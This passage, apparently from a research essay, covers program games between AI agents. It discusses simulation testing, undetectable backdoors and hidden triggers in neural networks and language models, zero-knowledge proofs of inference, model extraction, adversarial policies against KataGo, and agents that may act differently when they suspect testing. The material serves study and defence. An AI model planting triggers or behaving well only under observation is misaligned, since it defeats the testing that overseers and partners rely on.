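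A simulation is informative only if its input is identical to the real one. The tournament's announcement included an example program that broke this rule. It cooperated if its opponent would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but in the game the opponent faces the example program instead. An opponent that cooperates only with unconditional cooperators would pass this test, then defect and score 4 while the example program scores 0.

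The rival should run the copy on the exact file that it will submit. Simulation-based programs such as the ε-grounded FairBot do this during the game. Running the copy on a simpler stand-in may save computing time, but it may behave differently with the submitted file.

The random numbers also belong to the input. If the rival knows them in advance, a single run settles what the agent will do. Otherwise it has to repeat the test with fresh numbers. If the agent defects with probability *q*, the chance that it cooperates in 1,000 tests and then defects in the game is

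(1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × *q*,

which is never more than about 0.04%, whatever *q* is.

This calculation assumes that the numbers in the game come from the same source as those in the tests. An owner who could choose them could write an agent that defects on one number and supply that number in the game. For the tournament, one participant suggested using the hash of the first Bitcoin block produced after the deadline, which no entrant could have predicted.

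The three highest-scoring programs in the tournament ignored their opponents' code and acted randomly. This is weak evidence about more capable agents, but it suggests that few entrants made good use of the code they were given.

### Triggers that testing will not find

Testing a program on the exact input of a game doesn't show how it behaves on other inputs. An owner could include a *trigger*, a secret input that makes the agent do what the owner wants. As an earlier section explained, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) can hide even the existence of such an input.

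Suppose a trigger fires on one input in 2⁶⁴, which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The chance that a billion random tests include it is

10⁹ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 18 billion. A rival that suspected a trigger with a probability of 10% before the tests should still put it at almost exactly 10% afterwards. To have an even chance of finding the trigger, it would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ tests, which would take around 400 years at a billion tests per second.

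If the agent passes a billion tests on random inputs, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about three in a billion such inputs. But future inputs may not be random, because the owner knows the trigger and can send it at any time.

Machine-learning models can have hidden triggers too, usually called *backdoors*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can give any model a backdoor that nobody can detect from the model's outputs. For certain training methods, even someone who can inspect the whole model and its training data cannot detect it. This holds even if the trainer must use a prescribed algorithm on prescribed data and controls only the random choices made during training.

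*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors in models that developers obfuscate before release. In its example, a bank buys a model for loan applications from a consultancy, tests it on past applications and finds it accurate. But the consultancy has added a backdoor, and it sells applicants small changes to their records that guarantee approval. The paper proves that if iO and one-way functions exist, such a backdoor can remain undetectable even if the bank has the model's full architecture and weights. An outsider who sees some of the altered applications also can't work out how to alter a new one.

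The result assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their models, since otherwise the obfuscation itself would be suspicious. That assumption would hold if agents routinely exchanged obfuscated code. The threat is theoretical for now because these constructions use indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which is still impractical.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a similar result without obfuscation, for a restricted class of deep networks. The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and produce a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. A negotiating agent with this flaw might respond to a terrible offer as if it were a fair one. Every network in the class has such pairs of inputs, but under standard assumptions nobody can feasibly find them without the backdoor. The buyer therefore needs to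 know whether the trainer can produce these pairs, but even with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess, because networks with and without the backdoor are statistically almost identical.

### Proving a property of a hidden program

The owner can respond to these doubts by proving something about the program without revealing it. Badrinarayanan and colleagues developed *verifiable* indistinguishability obfuscation to do this. The owner and the recipient agree on a public test *P* that accepts or rejects a program's source code. The recipient can then check, without seeing the source, that the obfuscated program gives the same output on every input as some program that *P* accepts.

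In an earlier section, a firm's agent buys land for a warehouse using a program that accepts a price if the site value of 900 minus the price is at least 250. If each offer also includes a 128-bit reference number, the seller may worry that the program treats one secret number differently, which testing can't rule out. The firm could use a *P* that accepts only programs of the form "accept if *v* minus the price is at least *g*", where *v* and *g* can be any numbers. No program of this form can react to the reference number, so a valid proof rules out the secret trigger. The seller learns the form of the rule, but the values 900 and 250 stay hidden, because 800 and 150 would give the same price limit of 650.

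The method works as follows:

1. The owner obfuscates the program three times.
2. It adds a proof that at least two of the three files are honest obfuscations of equivalent programs that *P* accepts. The proof does not reveal which two.
3. The recipient checks the proof. To use the program, it runs all three files and takes the majority answer.

If one file is malicious, the two honest ones outvote it on every input.

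Using three files also helps protect the owner's secrets. Suppose all three contain the program with 900 and 250, and the proof relies on the first two. The owner could replace the third file with an obfuscation of the program with 800 and 150, and iO would hide the change. The proof could then rely on files one and three, so the owner could replace file two, and so on until all three files contained the other program. The recipient can't notice any of these steps, so it can't tell which pair of numbers the owner started with.

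This argument requires a short proof that the two programs are equivalent. As with the Turing-machine obfuscator in the previous section, such a proof is easy to produce for the land example but may be infeasible for a trained neural network. Badrinarayanan and colleagues say that all the applications of iO they know of meet this condition.

The choice of *P* limits what the owner can prove. It is easy to check that source code follows a template, but no general test can decide whether an arbitrary program ever betrays its partner. If the owner had a formal proof of good behaviour, it could in principle show in zero knowledge that the proof exists. This would give proof-based programs the evidence that obfuscation otherwise takes away.

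Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, makes another kind of check possible. The owner encrypts the agent's source code and sends it to the rival. The rival runs a checking program on the encrypted code, and this program outputs a 0 or a 1 with the rival's signature. The output is encrypted, so the rival sends it back to the owner, who decrypts it, checks that it contains only the signed digit, and returns it. The owner can't forge the answer because it can't forge the rival's signature.

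However, the owner does not know which check the rival ran. The rival could check whether the agent's concession threshold is above 50 instead of whether the agent is trustworthy. As with ordinary queries, about ten such exchanges would be enough to find the threshold. The rival also cannot be sure that the owner will deploy the code it encrypted.

### What can be proved about large models

Existing zero-knowledge proofs for language models mostly show that a hidden model gave a certain output on a certain input. Sanjaya and colleagues measured how long such proofs take for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using an existing system called zkGPT. On a machine with 192 processor cores, producing a response of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) took 0.095 seconds, and proving it took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Their own method proves different parts of the computation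 in parallel and is up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT.

Other systems handle larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports measurements for zkLLM, which hides the weights, on a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (2026) describes a method that is much faster but does not hide the weights, and that was tested on a 32-billion-parameter model.

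| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, measured by Sanjaya and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 147.7 s for 64 tokens | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s for a whole run | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | About 0.4 s per token | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | About 0.015 to 0.024 s per token | No |

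The times come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable. The gap between hidden and visible weights may also be closing. *Sable* reports that another system, FlashProve, hides the weights of a considerably larger model with a similar amount of computation per parameter used. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reached 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the model's layers, but reports just one run at that size.

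*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds to prove each token. If an agent reasons for 10,000 tokens before it acts, proving its decision would take between three minutes and two and a half hours. This might be acceptable for a major negotiation but not for frequent small decisions. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and judged that they still require too much computation for the largest models.

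A proof about one output doesn't rule out a hidden trigger that changes the program's behavior on other inputs. Ruling that out would take a proof about every possible input, and nobody knows how to produce one for a large language model. Zero-knowledge methods can keep the contents of a proof secret, but the owner must already have the proof.

The owner could instead prove that it trained the model honestly. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives a way to prove in zero knowledge how a hidden language model was trained. But the result from 2022 shows that a trainer can sometimes plant a backdoor through its random choices alone, even when it uses the right algorithm and data. We can infer that a proof of training should also show that the random numbers came from a source the trainer did not control, such as one that combines numbers from both parties.

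### One decision or all future decisions

In a one-shot game, the rival needs to know only what the agent will do on one input, which consists of the rival's own program and the game's random numbers. The owner therefore has no opportunity to insert a trigger. If the rival can test the copy on this input and make sure that the same program plays, the agent's behavior on other inputs doesn't matter.

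In a lasting partnership, new inputs keep arriving, and the owner may write some of them. A partner that sees each input before the agent acts can run its copy of the program first and treat every decision as a separate one-shot game. This doesn't work if the agent uses confidential information or has to act immediately. The owner could also behave well for years and send the trigger once the partner has much more to lose.

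The risk is greatest in a merger, where two organisations place all their assets under the control of one agent. Anyone who knows a trigger could take everything, and the other side would have nothing left to retaliate with. Before agreeing, each side would need assurance about how the agent would act on every input it might receive. Verifiable obfuscation with a strict test *P* could provide that assurance for a simple program.

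For a more complicated agent, the two sides could use the split design from the previous section, in which they write a readable main program together and keep private information in small hidden parts. The main program can limit what a hidden part does. If the main program accepts only a price between 1 and 1,000 from a hidden part, a trigger in that part could cause a bad purchase but couldn't transfer the assets.

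## How much of a strategy can a rival learn just by running it?

Even if an owner could give its agent's policy full VBB obfuscation, and the rival fully trusted the copy it received, the rival could still run the copy as often as it liked. For many policies, this is enough to work out the whole strategy. VBB obfuscation can't prevent this because it hides only what can't be learned from the program's inputs and outputs.

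### Finding a threshold in ten runs

Consider an agent that accepts any demand up to a secret threshold and refuses anything larger. The threshold is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, so there are 1,024 possibilities. A rival with a runnable copy first tries a demand of 512. If the agent accepts, the threshold is at least 512, and if it refuses, the threshold is at most 511. Either way, half the possibilities remain, and the next demand can halve them again. This method is called binary search. If the threshold is 50, it goes as follows:

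| Run | Demand | Answer | Thresholds still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Refuse | 0 to 511 |
| 2 | 256 | Refuse | 0 to 255 |
| 3 | 128 | Refuse | 0 to 127 |
| 4 | 64 | Refuse | 0 to 63 |
| 5 | 32 | Accept | 32 to 63 |
| 6 | 48 | Accept | 48 to 63 |
| 7 | 56 | Refuse | 48 to 55 |
| 8 | 52 | Refuse | 48 to 51 |
| 9 | 50 | Accept | 50 or 51 |
| 10 | 51 | Refuse | 50 |

No method is guaranteed to succeed in fewer than ten runs, since nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Widening the range hardly helps the owner, because a million possible thresholds take only 20 runs and a billion take 30. In a live negotiation, the rival would have to make these demands openly, and the first one the agent accepted might end the talks. A rival with a runnable copy can test them all without the owner finding out.

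If the agent returns more than yes or no, the rival needs even fewer runs. Some systems explain a refusal by giving the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, called a counterfactual explanation. If an agent refuses a demand of 600 and adds that it would have accepted 50, it reveals its threshold in one run.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studies how many queries it takes to recover a linear model. An agent using such a model might multiply the price, delivery time and warranty period by fixed weights, add up the results and accept if the total is high enough. If the agent responds to a refused offer with the nearest acceptable one, measured by straight-line distance, a rival can recover the whole rule from a single refusal. The nearest acceptable offer lies on the boundary between acceptance and refusal, and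 the line to it from the refused offer meets that boundary at a right angle, so the two offers fix the boundary's position and tilt. With some other measures of distance, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of features. An owner who lets the agent make such counter-offers therefore risks revealing the rule.

### What a learnable policy has left to hide

Binary search works here because the rival knows that the policy is a threshold rule. Learning theorists express such prior knowledge as a class of possible policies. A class is exactly learnable from queries if some algorithm can query any policy in the class a polynomial number of times and then produce a program that computes the same function.

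If a policy belongs to such a class, obfuscation cannot hide its behaviour, because the rival can run the learning algorithm on the obfuscated copy and get a readable program that makes the same decisions. Barak and colleagues note that their impossibility proof relies on a gap between having a program and querying it, and that this gap disappears for learnable functions. An obfuscator can still hide details of how the owner's original program reached its decisions, such as the site value of 900 in the land-buying example.

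### Learning a strategy that has a memory

In a repeated game, a policy can respond to everything the opponent has done so far, so the rival also has to work out what the policy remembers. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) does this for any policy that is a *finite automaton*, meaning that it has a fixed number of internal states, each with its own action, and switches between them based on the opponent's latest move. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) treats guessing a number and learning an automaton as the same kind of game between a learner and a teacher.

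A small example is "tit for two tats", a forgiving variant of tit for tat that defects only after the opponent has defected twice in a row. It has three states:

| State | Action | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no defection in the last round | Cooperate | Stay in A | Go to B |
| B: one defection | Cooperate | Go to A | Go to C |
| C: two or more defections in a row | Defect | Go to A | Stay in C |

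L* uses two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the rival asks what the policy does after a particular history of opponent moves. In an *equivalence query*, the rival proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it matches the policy. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a history after which the two act differently.

The algorithm treats two histories as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation after which the policy acts differently. The version in Worrell (2017), *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*, works as follows on tit for two tats, where *c* means that the opponent cooperated and *d* that it defected.

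1. The learner asks what the policy does at the start, after *c* and after *d*. It cooperates each time, so one state seems to be enough, and the learner proposes "always cooperate".
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample *dd*, after which the policy defects.
3. The learner looks for its mistake. It had treated the history *d* like the start of the game. But one more *d* leads to defection after the history *d* and to cooperation at the start. So *d* leads to a new state, and "add one more *d*" becomes a test for telling states apart.
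4. The learner applies this test to the histories it knows and to each of them extended by one move. The history *dd* matches neither known state, so it leads to a third.
5. Every further extension matches one of the three states. The learner proposes the three-state automaton, and a second equivalence query confirms it.

The learner's final table looks like this:

| History | Action now | Action after one more *d* | State |
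|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperate | Cooperate | A |
| *c* | Cooperate | Cooperate | A |
| *d* | Cooperate | Defect | B |
| *dc* | Cooperate | Cooperate | A |
| *dd* | Defect | Defect | C |
| *ddc* | Cooperate | Cooperate | A |
| *ddd* | Defect | Defect | C |

Filling it in takes the policy's actions after only 11 different histories. For an automaton with *m* states and two possible opponent moves, Worrell's bounds come to at most *m* equivalence queries and

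3*m*² + *m* log₂ *n*

membership queries, where *n* is the length of the longest counterexample. With 100 states and counterexamples of up to 100 moves, that is about 30,700 membership queries. A computer that can run the copy a thousand times a second would need about half a minute.

A rival that knows the automaton can calculate the best strategy against it. Carmel and Markovitch proposed this two-step approach for repeated games in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (1996), using their own algorithm to infer the opponent's automaton from its behaviour. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) applied L* to trained networks that process a sequence one item at a time.

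### Strategies with a password

A rival with a runnable copy can make membership queries, which show what the policy does after a chosen history, but it cannot directly check whether a proposed automaton is correct. It can instead test the proposal against the copy on many random histories, a substitute described in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990). If the tests find no counterexample, the proposal is very likely close to the real policy. For example, a proposal that is wrong on 1% of random histories has a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 tests.

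Random tests can miss a rare response, though. Angluin points out that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every finite automaton from membership queries alone, even if it knows roughly how many states there are, because an automaton can react only to one particular sequence of moves, like a password. If that sequence is 40 binary moves long, the automaton needs only about 40 states, but there are 2⁴⁰ such sequences, or about a trillion.

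Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, built such a password into a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their automaton requires its opponent to follow a fixed cycle of moves. Any deviation triggers a long punishment, which the opponent can end only by playing a secret random sequence of cooperation and defection. If the cycle has 20 moves, an opponent guessing them has a 1/2²⁰ chance of getting through, about one in a million. The time needed to learn the whole automaton grows exponentially with its number of states.

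Mor and colleagues also defined a class of simple strategies, which use no more states and no more changes of behaviour than their payoffs require. Fewer than 24*Q*³ of these strategies have *Q* states. For *Q* = 40, that is at most about 1.5 million, so a computer can check them all.

In their model, the opponent learns during the game and cannot take back a mistake. We can infer that a runnable copy makes the password strategy much weaker, because the rival can restart the copy after each mistake. If the copy cooperates throughout the cycle, its first defection shows that the rival's last move was wrong. The rival then restarts and tries the other move at that point, so it learns a 20-move cycle with at most 20 restarts. It still does not know how to end the punishment, but it can avoid being punished.

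### From keys to ordinary policies

A policy that contains a cryptographic key can be almost impossible to learn. For example, the agent from earlier sections uses a keyed pseudo-random function to decide when to bluff. A rival could record its choices in a million situations and still predict its choice in a new one only negligibly better than by guessing.

However, a rival that still has the copy can run it on the current situation. The key protects the decision only if the rival cannot run it this way, perhaps because the input includes information that only the owner knows.

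A keyed function also suits only decisions where the owner doesn't mind which action the agent takes in a given case. Bluffing can be one of these, because a bluff works best when nobody can predict it. But an owner would not want a random function to decide whether to pay £900,000 for a plot worth £400,000. The owner's interests determine most of what a useful agent does, and they usually call for similar responses to similar offers. A rival can learn from this regularity, so most of a realistic policy is probably closer to the threshold rule than to the keyed function.

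Even a regular policy can take a long time to learn exactly. For example, an agent might check 100 yes-or-no features of an offer, give each a whole-number weight, and accept if the total reaches a cutoff. Worrell's lecture treats such a rule as an automaton that reads the features one by one and keeps a running total. If the sizes of the weights and the cutoff add up to 1,000, the automaton has on the order of 100,000 states. L* would need up to about 3 × 10¹⁰ membership queries to learn it, which would take around eight hours at a million runs per second. If the offer has to satisfy two such rules at once, the number of states can rise to about 10¹⁰, and learning the policy at the same speed could take up to nearly ten million years.

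These figures are upper limits for one general method, and a rival that knew the form of the rules could use a faster one. It may also settle for an approximate copy. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use a model's explanations of its decisions, warns that a copy can match the original on ordinary inputs and still miss branches of a decision tree that those inputs never reach. A copy of a negotiating agent may therefore predict its response to common offers but miss a special rule for threats made on 29 February.

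### Searching for the best reply

In a program game, the rival only needs to know which of the programs it could submit would do best, and it can find this out without learning the policy. It can write a list of candidates, play each one against the copy, work out its payoff from the two actions, and submit the candidate with the highest payoff. If neither program makes random choices, one test game per candidate is enough.

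Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 happens to exploit a flaw in the agent. A rival that picks a candidate at random and plays once has a 0.01% chance of finding it. If it can test 30,000 random candidates first, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The rival doesn't have to understand why the winning candidate works. It could also ask a language model to write the candidates and improve them based on their scores. Lin, Zhu and colleagues did this in the experiments described earlier, although their model could read the opponent's code too.

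A rival gains nothing from the search if the policy cannot be exploited. Against the ε-grounded FairBot with a small ε, for example, a program does best by always cooperating, so a rival that tested every possible program would end up cooperating. The same search against the threshold agent would lead the rival to demand exactly 50. How much an owner loses by releasing a copy therefore depends on the policy and the game.

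### Copying a neural network

A rival can rarely copy a large neural network exactly by running it, but it can train a second network to imitate the first one's answers. This is called *model extraction*. Researchers first used it mainly on classifiers, but *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reports that they have since extended it to reinforcement-learning systems, which learn to choose actions by trial and error.

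*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the field to Tramèr and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that a moderate number of queries could closely copy linear models, decision trees and small neural networks. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), many online services at the time revealed extra information, such as a confidence score for each answer. Later researchers chose each query based on the previous answers, as in binary search.

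In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues distinguished between copying for accuracy, where the copy should give the right answers, and copying for fidelity, where it should give the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. A rival that wants to find the agent's mistakes needs fidelity.

*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attack that made an accurate copy of an image-classifying network with 5,000 queries. The attacker saw only the category that the network chose for each image, without confidence values. The copy correctly classified 81.58% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. An earlier method, DisGuide, reached 12.57% with the same number of queries, barely better than guessing. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how many of the target's mistakes the copy shared. Classifying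 photographs is also much simpler than following a strategy over many moves.

Random answers partly protect some networks from being copied. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) studied networks that encode their inputs randomly, so the same query can produce different answers. On handwritten digits, copies of these networks agreed with the original less often than copies of conventional networks did. On pictures of clothing there was little difference, and on CIFAR-10 copies of the random networks agreed slightly more often. Randomness would protect an agent even less if the rival had a program to run, because the rival could choose the random numbers itself unless a hidden key generated them.

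### Training an opponent against a fixed policy

A rival can also train an opponent directly against the agent without copying it first. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that fixing one player's policy turns a two-player game into a one-player problem, because the fixed player becomes part of the environment. They tested this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers trained a new blocker against a fixed runner, with unlimited access to the runner's actions but none to its weights or internal values.

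The training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner. The new blocker then won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up, but fell to the ground in contorted positions that disrupted the runner's play. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had not been winning by physically blocking it.

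The method worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. The trained opponents won 62% of their games against one of the three fixed wrestlers and 45% against another, in both cases less than the best ordinary opponents won.

Very strong players can have such weaknesses too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attack could query KataGo's neural network on any input but could not read its weights, and they note that anyone who can run a copy of an agent has this access. With less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, they produced an opponent that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones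 and then capturing the ring.

An obfuscated copy of KataGo would reveal somewhat less, since it could output only the final move and hide the network's move probabilities. But the humanoid experiment shows that actions alone can be enough. Both experiments used zero-sum games, so they are less informative about agents that could gain from cooperating.

A rival may not need a copy of the agent it wants to beat. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the trained opponent's games. He then won over 90% of his games, without a computer's help, against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running on a public server. Keeping an agent private may therefore not protect it if it resembles a publicly available one.

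KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to a small part of its training. The original attack largely stopped working, but the opponent, after further training, won 47% of 400 games against the updated version at the same superhuman setting. An owner that has released a runnable copy could also keep retraining its agent so that attacks developed on the copy stop working. But the owner gave the rival a copy so that the rival could test how the agent will act in the real game, and after retraining, those tests would no longer show this.

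## When is it worth letting a rival run one's policy?

An owner that keeps retraining its agent after releasing a copy protects the agent from attack but can't use the released policy as a commitment. If the owner can't change the policy and the rival can run it, the rival knows how the agent will respond and has to plan around that. In some games, this commitment gives the owner a higher payoff than secrecy would.

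### Choosing first

Game theorists call a player the *Stackelberg leader* if the other player learns its strategy before choosing. The other player is the follower. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the leader's advantage with this game, in which each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

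If both choose at once, player 1 plays Up, which gives it a higher payoff whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore plays Left, and each gets 1. If player 1 can commit to Down and show player 2 that it has, player 2 does better by playing Right, and player 1 gets 2.

Committing to a lottery is better still. Suppose player 1 commits to Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. Player 2 still prefers Right, which pays 0.51 on average compared with 0.49 for Left, and player 1 expects

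0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

Merely announcing Down would achieve nothing, because player 2 knows that player 1 would gain 1 by switching to Up at the last moment. The follower has to see the leader's choice before acting, which a runnable copy makes possible. The leader also has to be unable to go back on that choice, which requires something like the deposits or proofs of execution described earlier.

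Conitzer explains that a leader that commits to the best randomised strategy never does worse than in an ordinary equilibrium, as long as the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This guarantee covers a leader that chose its strategy expecting the follower to see it, but not an owner that wrote a policy for secret use and then lets a rival run it.

### Three games

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can gain by committing to a conditional policy, but not by committing to a fixed action. If it commits to cooperating, the rival defects and the agent gets 0. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that a player who submits its program first can use the rule "run the other program and copy its move". The rival then gets 3 if its program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates, and both players get 3 instead of 1. Unlike the ε-grounded FairBot, this program doesn't need to cooperate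 at random occasionally, because a rival that chooses second can submit a program that always cooperates.

A greedy leader could impose a lopsided bargain, as it could with open code. If it always defects against defectors and cooperates with cooperators only 40% of the time, the rival still does better by cooperating, and the leader's expected payoff is 3.6.

Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. Each player shows heads or tails, and the agent pays the rival 1 if they match and receives 1 if they differ. An agent that flips a fair coin expects 0 even if the rival knows its whole program, as long as it makes a new flip for each round. If the rival can run the copy with the same random number the agent will use, it sees the agent's move in advance and wins every round. The agent can also lose by revealing a flawed policy. If it shows heads 60% of the time, a rival that notices will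 always show heads, and the agent will lose 0.2 per round on average.

The third game is bargaining over 100 units. The rival makes one offer, which the agent accepts or refuses. If it refuses, it gets 30 from a deal elsewhere and the rival gets nothing, so the agent accepts any share of at least 30. Suppose the rival knows only that the agent's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 60. If it offers *s*, the agent accepts with probability *s*/60 and the rival keeps 100 − *s*, so the rival expects

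*s*(100 − *s*)/60.

This is highest at *s* = 50, so the agent gets 50. A rival with a runnable copy can find the minimum with a few queries and offer exactly 30.

The owner could instead write a policy that refuses anything below 70. A rival that has run the copy will offer 70, because keeping 30 is better than getting nothing. But a rival that couldn't run it would still offer 50. The agent would refuse and be left with 30.

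| Game and policy | Agent's payoff if the rival cannot run the policy | Agent's payoff if the rival can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, copying the rival's move | 1 | 3 |
| Matching pennies, fair coin flipped afresh | 0 | 0 |
| Matching pennies, fair coin that the rival can predict | 0 | −1 |
| Bargaining, accepting anything from 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Bargaining, accepting only 70 or more | 30 | 70 |

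The demand for 70 is risky, though, because the rival may have an alternative. If that alternative is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 60, the best minimum to publish is 65. The rival agrees whenever its alternative is worth less than 35, which happens 58% of the time, and the agent gets about 50.4 on average. In the other 42% of cases the talks fail, even though both sides would always prefer some split to their alternatives. If both sides publish a demand for 70, they never agree.

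### Paying to look

In these examples, the rival looks at the policy for free. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its exact action. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

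| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice expects the AI, Bobble, to take her money, so she walks out. Bobble then gives her access to some of its code, and she can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what it will do. Alice checking every time and Bobble always cooperating would not be a stable outcome, because if Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the fee and trust it without checking, and then Bobble would gain by defecting.

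Both therefore randomise in the new equilibrium. If Bobble defects with probability *d*, Alice expects 25 − 125*d* from trusting blindly and 25(1 − *d*) − 7 from simulating. These are equal when *d* = 0.07. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and 150 by defecting against blind trust, so it is indifferent when Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. Alice expects to gain $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks out, remains possible.

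Making simulation cheaper doesn't make Alice use it more often. When it costs $1,000, she still simulates five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. But Bobble defects only 1% of the time, and Alice's expected gain rises to $23,750. If simulation costs more than $20,000, she can no longer profit from it, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears. An owner in Bobble's position should therefore make its agent cheap to test.

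Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Suppose that if the simulated player could commit to a single action, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium. Then, except in some games with ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

In a zero-sum game, by contrast, simulation can benefit only the player who simulates. This supports Oesterheld's remark about trading firms, which keep their programs hidden. A firm with a perfectly randomised trading program would in theory lose nothing by revealing it, but a real program probably has patterns that a competitor could exploit. Oesterheld contrasted this with auctions, where a seller may publish the algorithm that picks the winner. This makes the seller a Stackelberg leader, and the bidders plan around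 its rules.

Simulation can also hurt the player who simulates. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, player 2 has an action that is better for it whatever player 1 does. Player 1 can rely on this and gets 2, while player 2 gets 1. If player 1 can simulate player 2 for free, a new equilibrium appears in which player 2 chooses its other action, knowing that player 1's best reply will give player 2 a payoff of 2 and player 1 only 1. This implies that a rival may have good reason to refuse a runnable copy. In the bargaining game, if the rival could show that it never ran the copy, the owner would have no reason to submit the policy that insists on 70.

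In an example about a joint business, both players lose if player 1 can easily simulate player 2. If they work together, each earns 100, and player 2 puts its share in an account with a four-letter password. Player 1 has almost no chance of guessing the password and would go to jail for a wrong guess. But by simulating player 2, it can learn the password and steal the money. Player 2 expects this, so it refuses to join.

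The model assumes that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from the real game, or at least can't react to the difference. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers have to allow for agents that understand their situation. If an agent can't tell whether it is being tested, testing may improve its behaviour as well as reveal it. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a tester that may simulate an agent several times and deploys it only if it acted as intended each time. According to the paper, even an agent with bad aims then has reason to act well most of the time.

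### Seeing the odds or seeing the move

A rival that runs a policy may learn only how likely each action is, because it can't predict the random numbers in the real game. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), the successor to *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, shows how much difference this makes.

In rock-paper-scissors, a robot that picks each move with probability 1/3, using fresh random numbers, loses nothing when a rival learns those probabilities. But if the owner instead picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, a rival that can run the chosen robot can see its move and win every time.

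Unpredictable random numbers protect an agent in a conflict, but they can destroy trust. In a trust game like Alice's, suppose each side gains 20 if the robot cooperates, while Alice loses 100 and the robot's owner, Bob, gains 100 if it defects. Simulating the robot reduces Alice's payoff by 2. If the robot always cooperates, Bob is tempted to replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still trust it after simulating. He has the same incentive to keep lowering the rate until it reaches 100/120, or about 83.3%, where Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the robot. She then can't recover the 2 she would lose by simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and the only remaining equilibrium is for her to walk out.

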